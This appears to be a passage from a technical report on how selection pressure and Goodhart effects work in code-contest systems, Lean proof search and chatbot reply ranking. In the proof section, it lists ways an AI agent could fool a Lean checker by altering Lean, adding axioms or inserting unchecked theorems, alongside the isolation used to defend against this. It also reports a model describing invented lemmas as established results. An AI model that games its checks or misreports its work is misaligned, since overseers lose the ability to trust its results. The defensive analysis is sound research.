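Example tests are a weak selector. For 92% of the validation problems, the largest model produced at least one program that passed the tests, but the full system solved only 34%.

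Larger test suites can also accept wrong programs. For each of several datasets, Li and colleagues took 50 problems that a smaller model had apparently solved and read one accepted program per problem. They found that 60% of the accepted programs were wrong on APPS, a collection of coding problems, and 30% on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions. The team's own dataset, CodeContests, initially had a rate of 62%, with about 12 tests per problem.

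To improve CodeContests, the team altered existing test inputs and kept a new input only if 30 known correct solutions all gave the same output. They also dropped problems with too few tests. With about 204 tests per problem, the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell to 4%, but 46% were either wrong or too slow for the contest's time limits. The solve rates in the table above are therefore somewhat too high. The Codeforces rankings avoid this problem because the site's own judge graded the programs.

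Li and colleagues point out that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the rate of false passes. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but one in 100,000 of its programs passes the tests anyway. The chance of a false pass is 1% with 1,000 draws, but a false pass is almost certain with a million. More draws therefore produce passing programs for more of the problems that the model cannot solve, even though the share of correct programs among those that pass on any one problem stays the same. So a Goodhart effect can arise with a pass/fail test, even though there is no score to maximize.

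### AlphaCode 2 and the learned score

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes AlphaCode's successor, which is based on the company's Gemini Pro model. AlphaCode 2 again generated up to a million programs per problem, now all in C++. About 5% passed the example tests, leaving an average of 50,000. It clustered these by behaviour, as before, and kept the ten largest clusters. A second Gemini model then estimated the probability that each program was correct, and AlphaCode 2 submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster.

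AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 Codeforces problems within ten submissions, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. Its filter applied less pressure than AlphaCode's, 3.0 nats, because a larger share of its programs passed. The scoring model, which selects the highest-scoring program in each of the ten largest clusters, could apply much more. If those clusters held all 50,000 survivors, with 5,000 in each, it would apply up to 7.5 nats.

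Much of that pressure probably had little effect on what the programs did. Programs in the same cluster had already given identical outputs on every generated input, so choosing among them by score could only change how fast the chosen program ran or how it behaved on other inputs. A scoring model that favoured something irrelevant, such as tidy formatting, would do less damage here than if it ranked all 50,000 programs together. The report does not compare results with and without the scoring model, so the model's contribution is unknown.

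The larger gain came from the model that wrote the programs. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match the solve rate AlphaCode reached with a million. Picking one program from 100 applies at most 3.6 nats of selection pressure, compared with 12.8 for picking one from a million. Even so, Google DeepMind called AlphaCode 2 "too costly to operate at scale".

### o1-ioi at the 2024 olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for school students with six problems, each divided into subtasks and worth up to 100 points. Contestants can make up to 50 submissions per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 reasoning model with extra training on code, in the 2024 contest under the same time and submission limits as the students (*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, 2025).

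The system drew 10,000 programs for each subtask according to the paper's description of the method, or for each problem according to its account of the contest. The model also wrote random test generators, and validators that checked whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. The system kept inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted, and used 256 of them to cluster the programs.

Each program received a score based on a learned scoring function, errors on the generated inputs, and failures on the public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it. OpenAI tuned the scoring weights by simulating submissions on problems from earlier olympiads. This fitted the weights to real contest results, much as HedgeTune uses trusted scores to choose n.

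The 50 chosen submissions per problem scored 213 points, which put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions would have averaged 156. With a limit of 10,000 submissions, the judge could test nearly all the samples, and o1-ioi scored 362.14 without a selection strategy, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The selection strategy therefore gained 57 points over random choice, or 28% of the 206 points gained with the higher limit.

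In OpenAI's simulated Codeforces contests, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without selection. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised this to 2092, and the full strategy, which added clustering and scoring, raised it to 2214. The test filter therefore accounted for about 70% of the improvement.

### o3 and a simpler rule

OpenAI later tried its o3 model on the same six olympiad problems. It drew 1,024 programs per problem from a single prompt, without splitting the problem into subtasks, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. They scored 395.64, well above the gold threshold.

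Keeping 50 programs out of 1,024 applies up to 3.0 nats of selection. The rule uses the amount of computation as a proxy score, on the assumption that a program with more reasoning behind it is more likely to be right. Without a contest score for 50 random o3 programs, it is hard to tell how much this rule helped. o3 was also much stronger than o1-ioi and may have done well with almost any rule.

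OpenAI presents o3 as a model that does not depend on selection strategies designed by people for coding. Its Codeforces rating of 2724 nevertheless involved a learned scoring function, which ranked 1,162 programs per problem to choose ten submissions. An appendix lists how many of the 1,162 were correct for each of 102 problems and how many submissions failed before one passed. Adding up these figures shows what the ranking contributed:

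| Submitted for each problem | Problems solved, of 102 |
|---|---|
| One random program | 46 on average |
| The top-ranked program | 62 |
| Ten random programs | 62 on average |
| The ten top-ranked programs | 73 |
| All 1,162 programs | 79 |

Taking only the top-ranked of 1,162 programs is ordinary best-of-n sampling, and it applies up to 6.1 nats of selection pressure on a learned score. It raised the share of problems solved from 45% to 61%, which matched drawing ten random programs and having a judge pick the right one. In Cobbe's experiment with school maths, accuracy was already falling at this selection strength. OpenAI's scorer may also have passed its peak, since these figures include no sample sizes between 1 and 1,162, but it still did far better than a single draw.

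With ten submissions, the system missed a correct program in the pool on only six problems, each of which had between one and seven correct programs. On another problem with just six correct programs, the scorer ranked one of them first. The pool had no correct program for 23 problems, so o3 failed on Codeforces more often because it hadn't generated a correct program than because it hadn't recognised one.

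### GenCluster

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested a similar approach on the 2025 olympiad, using gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Their system, GenCluster, sampled 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks and grouped them by their outputs on 100 generated inputs.

GenCluster ranked the clusters with a tournament. From each cluster, it took the program with the longest reasoning. A language model compared that program with those from ten randomly chosen clusters, picking the better one each time. GenCluster then submitted programs from the clusters with the most wins and scored 446.75, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

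Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways to choose the 50 submissions per problem from the same pool:

| Selection rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters closest to the majority output | 314.22 |
| Tournament with a random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament with the longest-reasoned program from each cluster | 446.75 |

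Choosing the largest clusters, which had helped AlphaCode, did no better than chance. Choosing by agreement works only if correct programs behave alike more often than wrong ones, and on the hardest olympiad problems the model rarely wrote a correct program. Having a model judge pairs of programs added more than 100 points.

Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning from the whole pool scored 23 points worse than random choice, but using length to choose a representative within each cluster added 40 points to the tournament's score. Samadi and colleagues note that long reasoning can also be a sign of confusion. Across the whole pool, length may mostly pick out programs from confused attempts, whereas programs within a cluster behave almost identically. These scores come from one pool of programs, so the 23-point loss could be partly luck.

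The same rule seems to have worked well enough for o3, but OpenAI applied it with less selection pressure. Taking the 50 longest from a pool of 5,000 would apply up to 4.6 nats, compared with 3.0 for OpenAI's 50 out of 1,024. GenCluster also had to spread its submissions across a problem's subtasks, which made its selection even stronger.

GenCluster's submitted score rose steadily from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000, with no sign of a peak. The best possible score from the same pool rose faster, so the tournament's selections fell further short of it as the pool grew. The best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked clusters on 35 of the 39 subtasks, but each problem allows only 50 submissions across all its subtasks. Playing more than ten games per cluster brought little improvement, which suggests that the judging model's errors, and not just chance in the pairings,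 limited the ranking.

### Tests, agreement and learned scores

The next table lists each system's sources of selection pressure separately. No method of picking one program from n can apply more pressure than the best-of-n value, so the last column gives the most pressure that all the stages, including the contest judge, can apply together.

| System | Programs drawn | Tests | Agreement | Learned score or other proxy | Ceiling (nats) |
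|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | 1,000,000 per problem | 4.2 to 4.9 nats | Ten largest clusters | None | 12.8 |
| AlphaCode 2 | 1,000,000 per problem | 3.0 nats | Ten largest clusters | Up to about 7.5 nats, within clusters | 12.8 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 per subtask | Part of a combined score | Clusters scored as groups | Part of a combined score | 8.2 |
| GenCluster | 5,000 per subtask | Removes programs that do not compile or give no output | Clusters, but not ranked by size | Tournament judged by a language model | 7.5 |
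| o3 on Codeforces | 1,162 per problem | Within the model's reasoning | None | Up to 6.1 nats for the top program | 6.1 |
| o3 at the IOI | 1,024 per problem | Within the model's reasoning | None | Up to 3.0 nats, on computation used | 5.9 |

The ceiling on selection pressure fell by more than half between AlphaCode and o3, but the share that came from imperfect scores did not fall in the same way. AlphaCode selected entirely by running programs, while the later systems used learned scores, a judging model or the amount of reasoning. At the IOI, much of the selection also came from the hidden tests, which could contribute up to ln 50, or 3.9 nats, by identifying the best of 50 submissions. Someone using the same method at work would have no hidden tests, and so would lack this stage of selection.

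### Why the counts fell

AlphaCode's model wrote each program straight through, in at most 768 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write), and the pipeline did all the testing afterwards. o3 can run code while it reasons. OpenAI found that when a solution is hard to check, o3 often writes a second, slower but simpler program, runs both on small random inputs, and compares the outputs. If they differ, it can revise its original program before answering.

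A single sample from o3 may therefore be the result of several drafts and many tests. Some of the selection that AlphaCode did by discarding hundreds of thousands of programs now happens inside the chain of reasoning, where the formulas for selection pressure do not count it. OpenAI argues that this drafting and testing replaced the clustering and ranking it had built for o1-ioi.

Self-testing plausibly explains part of the fall in sample counts, but it cannot explain all of it. AlphaCode 2 could match its predecessor with a ten-thousandth of the samples, although its models did not test their own programs. o1-ioi could already run and revise its code, yet OpenAI still drew 10,000 samples from it. Better models write correct programs more often, with or without testing, so they need fewer samples. Running o3 with code execution switched off would help separate the two causes, but OpenAI did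 not do this.

GenCluster is an exception to the downward trend in sample counts. It appeared eight months after OpenAI's paper and sampled an average of 32,500 programs per problem, about 32 times as many as o3. Its model is prompted to reason step by step and then write one finished program, while the pipeline runs and compares the programs. This division of labour is closer to AlphaCode's than to o3's. The high count is therefore consistent with the explanation for the trend, which is that a large pool and an outside selector can partly compensate when the model doesn't test its own work.

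Sampling fewer programs also doesn't necessarily take less computation. GenCluster used about 7.3 billion tokens to write its programs, or roughly 37,000 per program and 1.2 billion per problem. Its tournament used another 7.3 billion, bringing the total to about 2.4 billion per problem. A million AlphaCode programs would contain at most 768 million tokens. GenCluster therefore used at least three times as many tokens per problem as AlphaCode, even though it sampled about one-thirtieth as many programs.

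### Contest runs in 2025 and 2026

Companies have revealed less about selection as their scores have improved. OpenAI reported 533.29 points at the 2025 IOI, which would have placed sixth among the contestants, but Samadi and colleagues note that it had not disclosed its method or computing budget. That autumn, OpenAI and Google also reported gold-level results at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams, again with few details. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, OpenAI's ICPC entry was an ensemble of general reasoning models that solved all twelve problems. An ensemble has to choose among its members' programs, but the description doesn't include the selection rule or the number of candidates.

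OpenAI disclosed slightly more about its exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, a contest in Japan for elite programmers. One of its researchers described the system as a model with a "small harness" for using more computation at inference. The Decoder reports that it solved all five problems and easily beat the human finalists. Several attempts at two of the problems failed during the first two hours, so the system was evidently still searching, and using the judge's verdicts, on hard enough problems.

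*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) gives NVIDIA's self-reported score of 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 IOI, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. The best student scored 498.27, which Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms.

The system's inference method, GenCorrect, generates a varied set of programs, evaluates them and uses the feedback to refine them over several rounds. On the 2025 problems, extra training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model from 130 to 291, and GenCorrect added more than that, raising it to 468. That was higher than GenCluster's score with a 120-billion-parameter model. As with evolutionary search, the number of programs would be a poor measure of selection pressure, because each round builds on the last.

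## Proof search against Lean: very large budgets with a sound check

Unlike a contest's example tests, a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof, however many the system tries. Google DeepMind has relied on this to search for much longer, using an average of 500 chip-days per problem in its largest experiments. The main weakness still remaining is that the formal statement of the problem may not express what the mathematician meant.

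### Lean and its kernel

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Users usually build a proof with tactics, which are small programs that each advance the argument by a step, such as simplifying an equation or splitting a claim into cases. After each tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the established facts and the remaining goals. A placeholder called "sorry" closes a goal without proving it, so the user can return to it later.

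Tactics build a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. A small program called the kernel then checks the term and rejects it if any step is invalid, however the user or the AI system arrived at it. A bug in a tactic, even a complicated one, therefore does not endanger the result.

### A search over proof steps

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which adapts the method of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess and Go program. AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game. The proof state is the position, a tactic is a move, and each move loses a point, which encourages short proofs.

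A proof network with 3 billion parameters reads the proof state, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search runs the suggested tactics in Lean, discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. It then extends the branches that look most promising, but also sometimes extends those it has explored less. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the search must prove all of them, so it concentrates on the one that looks hardest.

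AlphaProof's network learned mostly from its own attempts to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, which a Gemini language model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but they still worked as practice material because each was a definite statement to prove or disprove.

This kind of search can apply far more selection pressure than best-of-n. Suppose the network picks a workable tactic one time in ten at each of 20 steps (invented figures). It would write the whole proof in a single draw with probability 10⁻²⁰, so finding a proof that passes the check amounts to 46 nats of selection. Best-of-n would need around 10²⁰ draws to find it, whereas a tree search can keep a good first step and vary only the second. Selecting from AlphaCode's million programs could apply at most 12.8 nats.

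AlphaProof's search relies on the network's estimate of the steps remaining, which can be badly wrong. A bad estimate makes AlphaProof spend time on hopeless branches or abandon a good one. AlphaProof still cannot return a false proof, because the Lean kernel checks the finished proof without using the estimate.

### Training on a single problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train further on that problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the target statement, such as simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, and a program makes small, systematic changes to the hypotheses and goals. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target, are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of variants per problem.

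AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the target and its variants, starting from the trained network. Each proof or disproof that Lean accepts becomes training data, and AlphaProof stops once it has proved the target.

The supplement by Hubert and colleagues gives solve rates by subject for formal-IMO, a set of 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Experts translated these problems into Lean by hand and left out geometry, which Lean's library did not yet cover well. The last column covers 189 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. A TPU-day is one TPU, a Google AI chip, running for a day.

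| Average budget per problem | Method | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | All formal-IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

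The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest. Over that range, AlphaProof's solve rate on formal-IMO rose by about 4.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. In combinatorics, its weakest subject, the rate rose by only about 1.6 points per tenfold increase.

None of the columns shows the fall in quality that appears when a learned score makes the final choice, but one subject did get worse. On the 20 Putnam geometry problems, the solve rate fell from 39.5% at 12 TPU-hours to 30.0% at 50 TPU-days, a difference of about two problems. The two budgets use different methods, and a retrained network can miss a proof that a long search with the original network would find. When that happens, the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

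These budgets are only practical for demonstrations. At 500 TPU-days each, the benchmark's 258 olympiad problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the roughly 80,000 used in the main reinforcement learning run that taught AlphaProof to prove theorems in general.

### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five students solved. Each of its three solutions took two to three days of test-time training, far longer than the contest allows. The combined score of 28 out of 42 was equivalent to a silver medal, one point short of gold. The systems solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

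Some of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, as in "find all functions such that…". For each of these, a Gemini model generated 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one, and eliminated 99% of the wrong answers on one problem, 98% on another and 7% on the hardest. A candidate became AlphaProof's answer only when it came with a proof, so unlike in a vote, the most common guess had no advantage and a wrong one could not be chosen.

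Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. They failed to translate one of the combinatorics problems on the first day, which suggests that even specialists can easily get a formal statement wrong.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, moved from contest problems to open research questions. In their system, AlphaProof Nexus, the general language model Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof sketch, a Lean file that may still contain gaps. Lean checks the sketch after each change, and the model uses the error messages to revise it.

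The most elaborate version also sends individual gaps to AlphaProof and keeps a shared population of sketches, in the style of Google DeepMind's evolutionary system AlphaEvolve. Lean only passes or fails a proof, so it can't rank unfinished sketches. A cheaper Gemini model therefore compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns these comparisons into chess-style ratings. The system is more likely to start new attempts from highly rated sketches.

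The team ran this version on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, with a limit of 3,000 rounds of work per problem. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solution cost about 39 times that amount, or roughly $12,000 at $300 an attempt.

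It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences and their properties.

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a sample of problems that the search had failed to solve. Many of these sketches moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the target, even when the model was told not to do this. Others relied on lemmas that the model had invented but described as established results. The rating model scored these sketches too highly, which is a Goodhart effect on the learned score. This only wasted search, because Lean does not accept a proof with gaps.

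A much simpler version, with neither AlphaProof nor the shared population, later solved the same nine Erdős problems, but it cost more on the harder ones. The team tested it only on problems the full system had already solved, so this doesn't show how it would have done on the other 344.

A larger comparison comes from *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. General language models get a Lean installation and a few ordinary tools, and try to prove or disprove the same 492 conjectures with at most $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for Nexus. These models are newer than the one inside Nexus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simpler design.

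The conjectures that Opus 4.8 resolved cost an average of $10 each. If every failed attempt used its full $50 budget, the average cost per resolved conjecture, including failures, was about $127. The best model resolved 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200 each. Solve rates rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau.

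### Who can use a prover

AlphaProof's results at the 2024 olympiad and on the benchmarks were demonstrations. Hubert and colleagues mention an interactive tool for exploring the system, but they expect that most academic groups could not carry out the training AlphaProof requires.

Tsoukalas and colleagues describe research projects that used Nexus in optimisation, graph theory, algebraic geometry and quantum optics. They or their collaborators chose the questions. According to Aarhus University, Gergely Bérczi, one of its mathematicians and a co-author of the paper, was the first research mathematician to work with Nexus, which runs autonomously "over hours or days". This is closer to production use than an olympiad is, but ordinary customers can't buy Nexus as a service.

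Outsiders can use other systems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic that has a public API, and two open-source systems, Numina-Lean-Agent and Mistral's Leanstral. Anyone with access to a commercial language model can also run Adamczewski's published code.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public repository of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research problems, and compares several systems on 100 of the others. Claude Opus 5 with Lean as a tool proved 68%, a development version of Nexus 66%, AlphaProof alone up to 48.7%, and Leanstral 38%. On these problems at least, a customer with a general model and free software can do about as well as Google DeepMind's specialised system.

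### Why more search cannot prove a false theorem

A false statement has no valid proof, so the chance of a false pass is zero for any number of draws. This doesn't depend on how the search generates candidates, so it applies to tree search, evolution and test-time training as well as best-of-n.

The argument requires the chance of accepting an invalid proof to be exactly zero. If the checker has a flaw that one candidate in a billion exploits, a large enough search would probably find it, and a system trained on the checker's verdicts might learn to look for it. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that kernel bugs are possible in theory but describes kernel checking as the most rigorous method available in practice.

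The software around the kernel is a larger target, especially when an AI agent can run commands on the machine that holds Lean. Adamczewski lists several possible attacks:

- The agent could alter Lean or its library.
- It could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.
- It could add an axiom that assumes the result.
- It could use Lean's programming features to insert a theorem that the kernel never checked.

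*OEIS Open* guards against these with three isolated containers. The agent works in the first, and only the text of its proof leaves it. The second compiles the text with a clean copy of Lean. In the third, a program called SafeVerify compares the result with the original statement, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and runs everything through the kernel again. The user still has to trust the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation of the containers.

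Adamczewski also ran a second checker, Comparator, on all of Opus 4.8's submissions. It rejected the solutions SafeVerify had accepted for five conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources. The total fell from 147 to 144. The checkers disagreed on seven of the 492 conjectures, so the choice of checker can matter even when both use the same kernel.

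### Solving the wrong statement

A misformalisation is a formal statement that does not match the intended one. A small detail can cause it. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a translator who forgets this can turn a hard conjecture into an easy one. A statement's hypotheses may also contradict each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover can then prove the conclusion without doing any of the intended mathematics. Hubert and colleagues found statements of this kind in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark, and corrected them before testing AlphaProof.

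Misformalisation, where the Lean statement doesn't match the problem the user wants solved, is the Goodhart failure of formal proof search. The search uses a proof that Lean accepts as a proxy for a solution to that problem. Lean's kernel guarantees that the proof proves the formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement matches the intended problem.

Such errors are common even in carefully reviewed collections. Contributors to the Formal Conjectures repository have fixed 291 misformalisations. Some came from translation, some from details the original text left implicit, and some from mistakes in the original. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof and other provers across the repository. *Formal Conjectures* reports that when people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mainly find misformalisations. The paper does not specify how many of the 291 were found this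 way.

Tsoukalas and colleagues document three cases. Two were among the nine solved Erdős problems, numbers 125 and 741(i), which ask about the density of a set of whole numbers. The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of numbers up to N that belong to it. If there is no limit, the set has no natural density, and a claim that its density is positive is false for a reason that may have nothing to do with the intended question. Nexus first solved both problems using natural density. The original wording was then changed to "lower density" for one problem and "upper density" for the other, and Nexus solved the corrected versions too.

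The third case was problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green. Nexus solved a version about real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Nexus couldn't immediately solve that version. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample, and Nexus proved that it worked.

An unfaithful statement does not always help the prover. An audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were still valid problems and at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and only three were weaker than intended. The mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove a formal statement of Erdős problem 124 that included an unintended extra hypothesis. The proof did not use that hypothesis, so it also settled the intended problem.

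Weakened statements are still overrepresented among solved problems because they are easier. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 statements are flawed in a way that makes them easy. If a prover solves 90% of those and 2% of the faithful ones, it produces 45 spurious solutions and 19 real ones, so about 70% of its apparent successes are spurious. A prover working on very hard problems might therefore mostly find errors in the statements.

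If a stronger prover solved 25% of the faithful statements and the same 90% of the flawed ones, the spurious share would fall to 16%. Stronger selection would make the proxy more reliable, the reverse of the usual Goodhart pattern, because more search lets the prover solve harder faithful statements without changing what any statement means. More search does not help when the intended version of a problem is still too hard, since the prover can then solve only a flawed version.

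The risk would be greater if the same system also chose the statement. A system that wrote several translations of a problem and kept whichever one it could prove would select for translations that are too easy. Automatic translators make enough mistakes for this to happen. Before the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof's translator was right on the first attempt for 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems, and for only a third of those in combinatorics.

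Fixing the statement in advance prevents that kind of selection. The repository already contained a formal version of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, when a counterexample appeared in 2026. A formal proof against that version confirmed the counterexample.

Gemini translated the OEIS conjectures, and Nexus first had to prove that the formal definition of each sequence gave the correct opening terms. People then reviewed the solved statements and judged 44 to be both faithful and previously unproved. Adamczewski used the same translations without further review and thinks some are probably wrong. The 147 conjectures that Opus 4.8 resolved may therefore include spurious solutions. People would have to read the statements to find them, because the kernel would accept the same proofs again.

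## Chat products: ranked replies and parallel-thinking tiers

Ordinary conversation has no proof checker or example tests, so a chat service that generates several replies needs another way to choose between them. Early chatbots ranked their candidate replies by a score. In the paid settings whose workings OpenAI and xAI have described, a model reads the work of several agents and writes the answer itself. Both methods usually use only 4 to 20 candidates or agents per reply.

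### Meena and LaMDA

Meena, a Google research chatbot, generated 20 replies to each message and returned the one with the highest probability under the model. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of the two scores was about ten percentage points higher with 20 candidates than with one. With 400 candidates, fewer replies made sense than with 20, and specificity improved little.

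By the best-of-n formula, choosing among 20 candidates applies up to 2.0 nats of selection pressure, and choosing among 400 applies up to 5.0. The true figures are probably lower, because a model is more likely to repeat a short reply than a long one. Selecting with Cobbe's maths verifier also began to make results worse at around 5 nats. But Meena was tested with only three values of n, so the best value could be well below 400.

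Probability is a poor proxy for good conversation because the most likely replies tend to be dull. Adiwardana and colleagues also tried beam search, which looks directly for highly probable text. When they asked the model why it liked the ocean, seven of the top ten replies were variants of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Random sampling produced answers about snorkelling, marine biology and growing up in the desert.

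Human ratings can also be a poor proxy if they measure too little. To show this, the team built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot, so the team also measured specificity. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which describes Google's next chatbot, added a third rating for how interesting a reply was. It gives the example of someone who asks how to throw a ball and is told to pick it up and throw it, which is sensible and specific but not much of an answer.

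The basic version of LaMDA drew 16 candidates (up to 1.8 nats) and ranked them by probability and length. Google also trained a version that removed replies a classifier considered unsafe and ranked the rest by predicted quality, using crowd workers' labels from 6,400 conversations. Thoppilan and colleagues deliberately distinguished interestingness from a reply's ability to keep the user talking. Chai Research, which has a popular chat app, aimed to keep users talking.

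### Chai's engagement trial

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on Chai, an app that then had millions of daily users and offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. For each message, the app used a reward model to pick the best of four replies, which is up to 0.64 nats of selection.

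The replies came from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that Chai had trained further on novels. The reward model was much smaller, usually a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It read the recent conversation along with a candidate reply and predicted how the user would react. Chai did not need to pay anyone to label its training data, because the app's records already showed how users had reacted to about 50 million replies. The team tried three definitions of a good reply:

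- The user went on sending messages.
- The user did not press the button that requests a different reply.
- Both of these happened.

Chai randomly assigned users to the chatbot alone or to the same chatbot with selection, usually for about twelve hours, and compared the average length of their conversations. In a longer test, it randomly assigned new users to the plain chatbot or to the chatbot with one of the three reward models, and followed them for 30 days. Its retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 people. The table shows the changes relative to the plain chatbot.

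| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| Not request a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users with the plain chatbot were still active on day 30 (an invented figure), about 13% of users with the best reward model would have been.

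The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the lowest user retention of the three. One possible reason is that users tend to answer a reply that ends in a question, whether or not they are enjoying the conversation. If the margins in the table are standard errors, the gap in retention between the first two models is about twice its standard error, so some of it could be chance. Still, conversation length looks like a doubtful proxy even for Chai's commercial goal, let alone for what is good for the user.

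The effect of selection depended heavily on the quality of the scorer. Choosing among four candidates applied the same 0.64 nats of selection pressure in every case, but the gain in conversation length ranged from 0.8% with an early reward model trained on 165,000 examples to 51% with one trained on 12 million. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for a tenfold increase in the reward model's size.

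### Why Chai stayed at four candidates

Conversations were 6.9% longer with 8 candidates than with 4, and 13.6% longer with 16. The gains were roughly proportional to the extra nats, with no sign of a peak. But doubling the number of candidates also doubled the compute needed to generate replies. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay, conversations became 3.0% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. A two-second delay would have cancelled most of the benefit of going from 4 candidates to 8.

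They kept n at 4 as a compromise between quality, cost and delay. Goodhart effects played no part in the decision, and this experiment was unlikely to reveal any. It measured conversation length, which is close to what the reward model was trained to predict, so it mainly tested whether the model's predictions were accurate.

The preprint is unfinished, with placeholders where some results should be. Its abstract gives an increase in conversation length of "up to 70%", but that figure doesn't appear in the results. It may combine the 51% gain from the best reward model with the further 13.6% from using 16 candidates, which would give about 71%.

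Choosing one of four replies is weak selection, but the app does it for every message, and the nats add up over successive rounds. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, or about five chatbot replies. Five replies allow up to 3.2 nats, as much as a single best-of-64, and 50 replies allow up to 32. No selector compares whole conversations, so this is not like searching for the most engaging conversation possible, but a small preference in the scorer can still affect everything the chatbot writes. As a hypothetical example, if a quarter of candidate replies flattered the user and the reward model always scored flattery higher, 68% of the replies that users saw would be flattering.

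### What the trial left out

Chai measured whether people kept talking, came back and accepted the replies they got. It did not measure whether they were glad to have spent the time, felt less lonely or slept worse. A user who returns every day because they enjoy the app counts as retained, and so does one who returns because they find it hard to stop.

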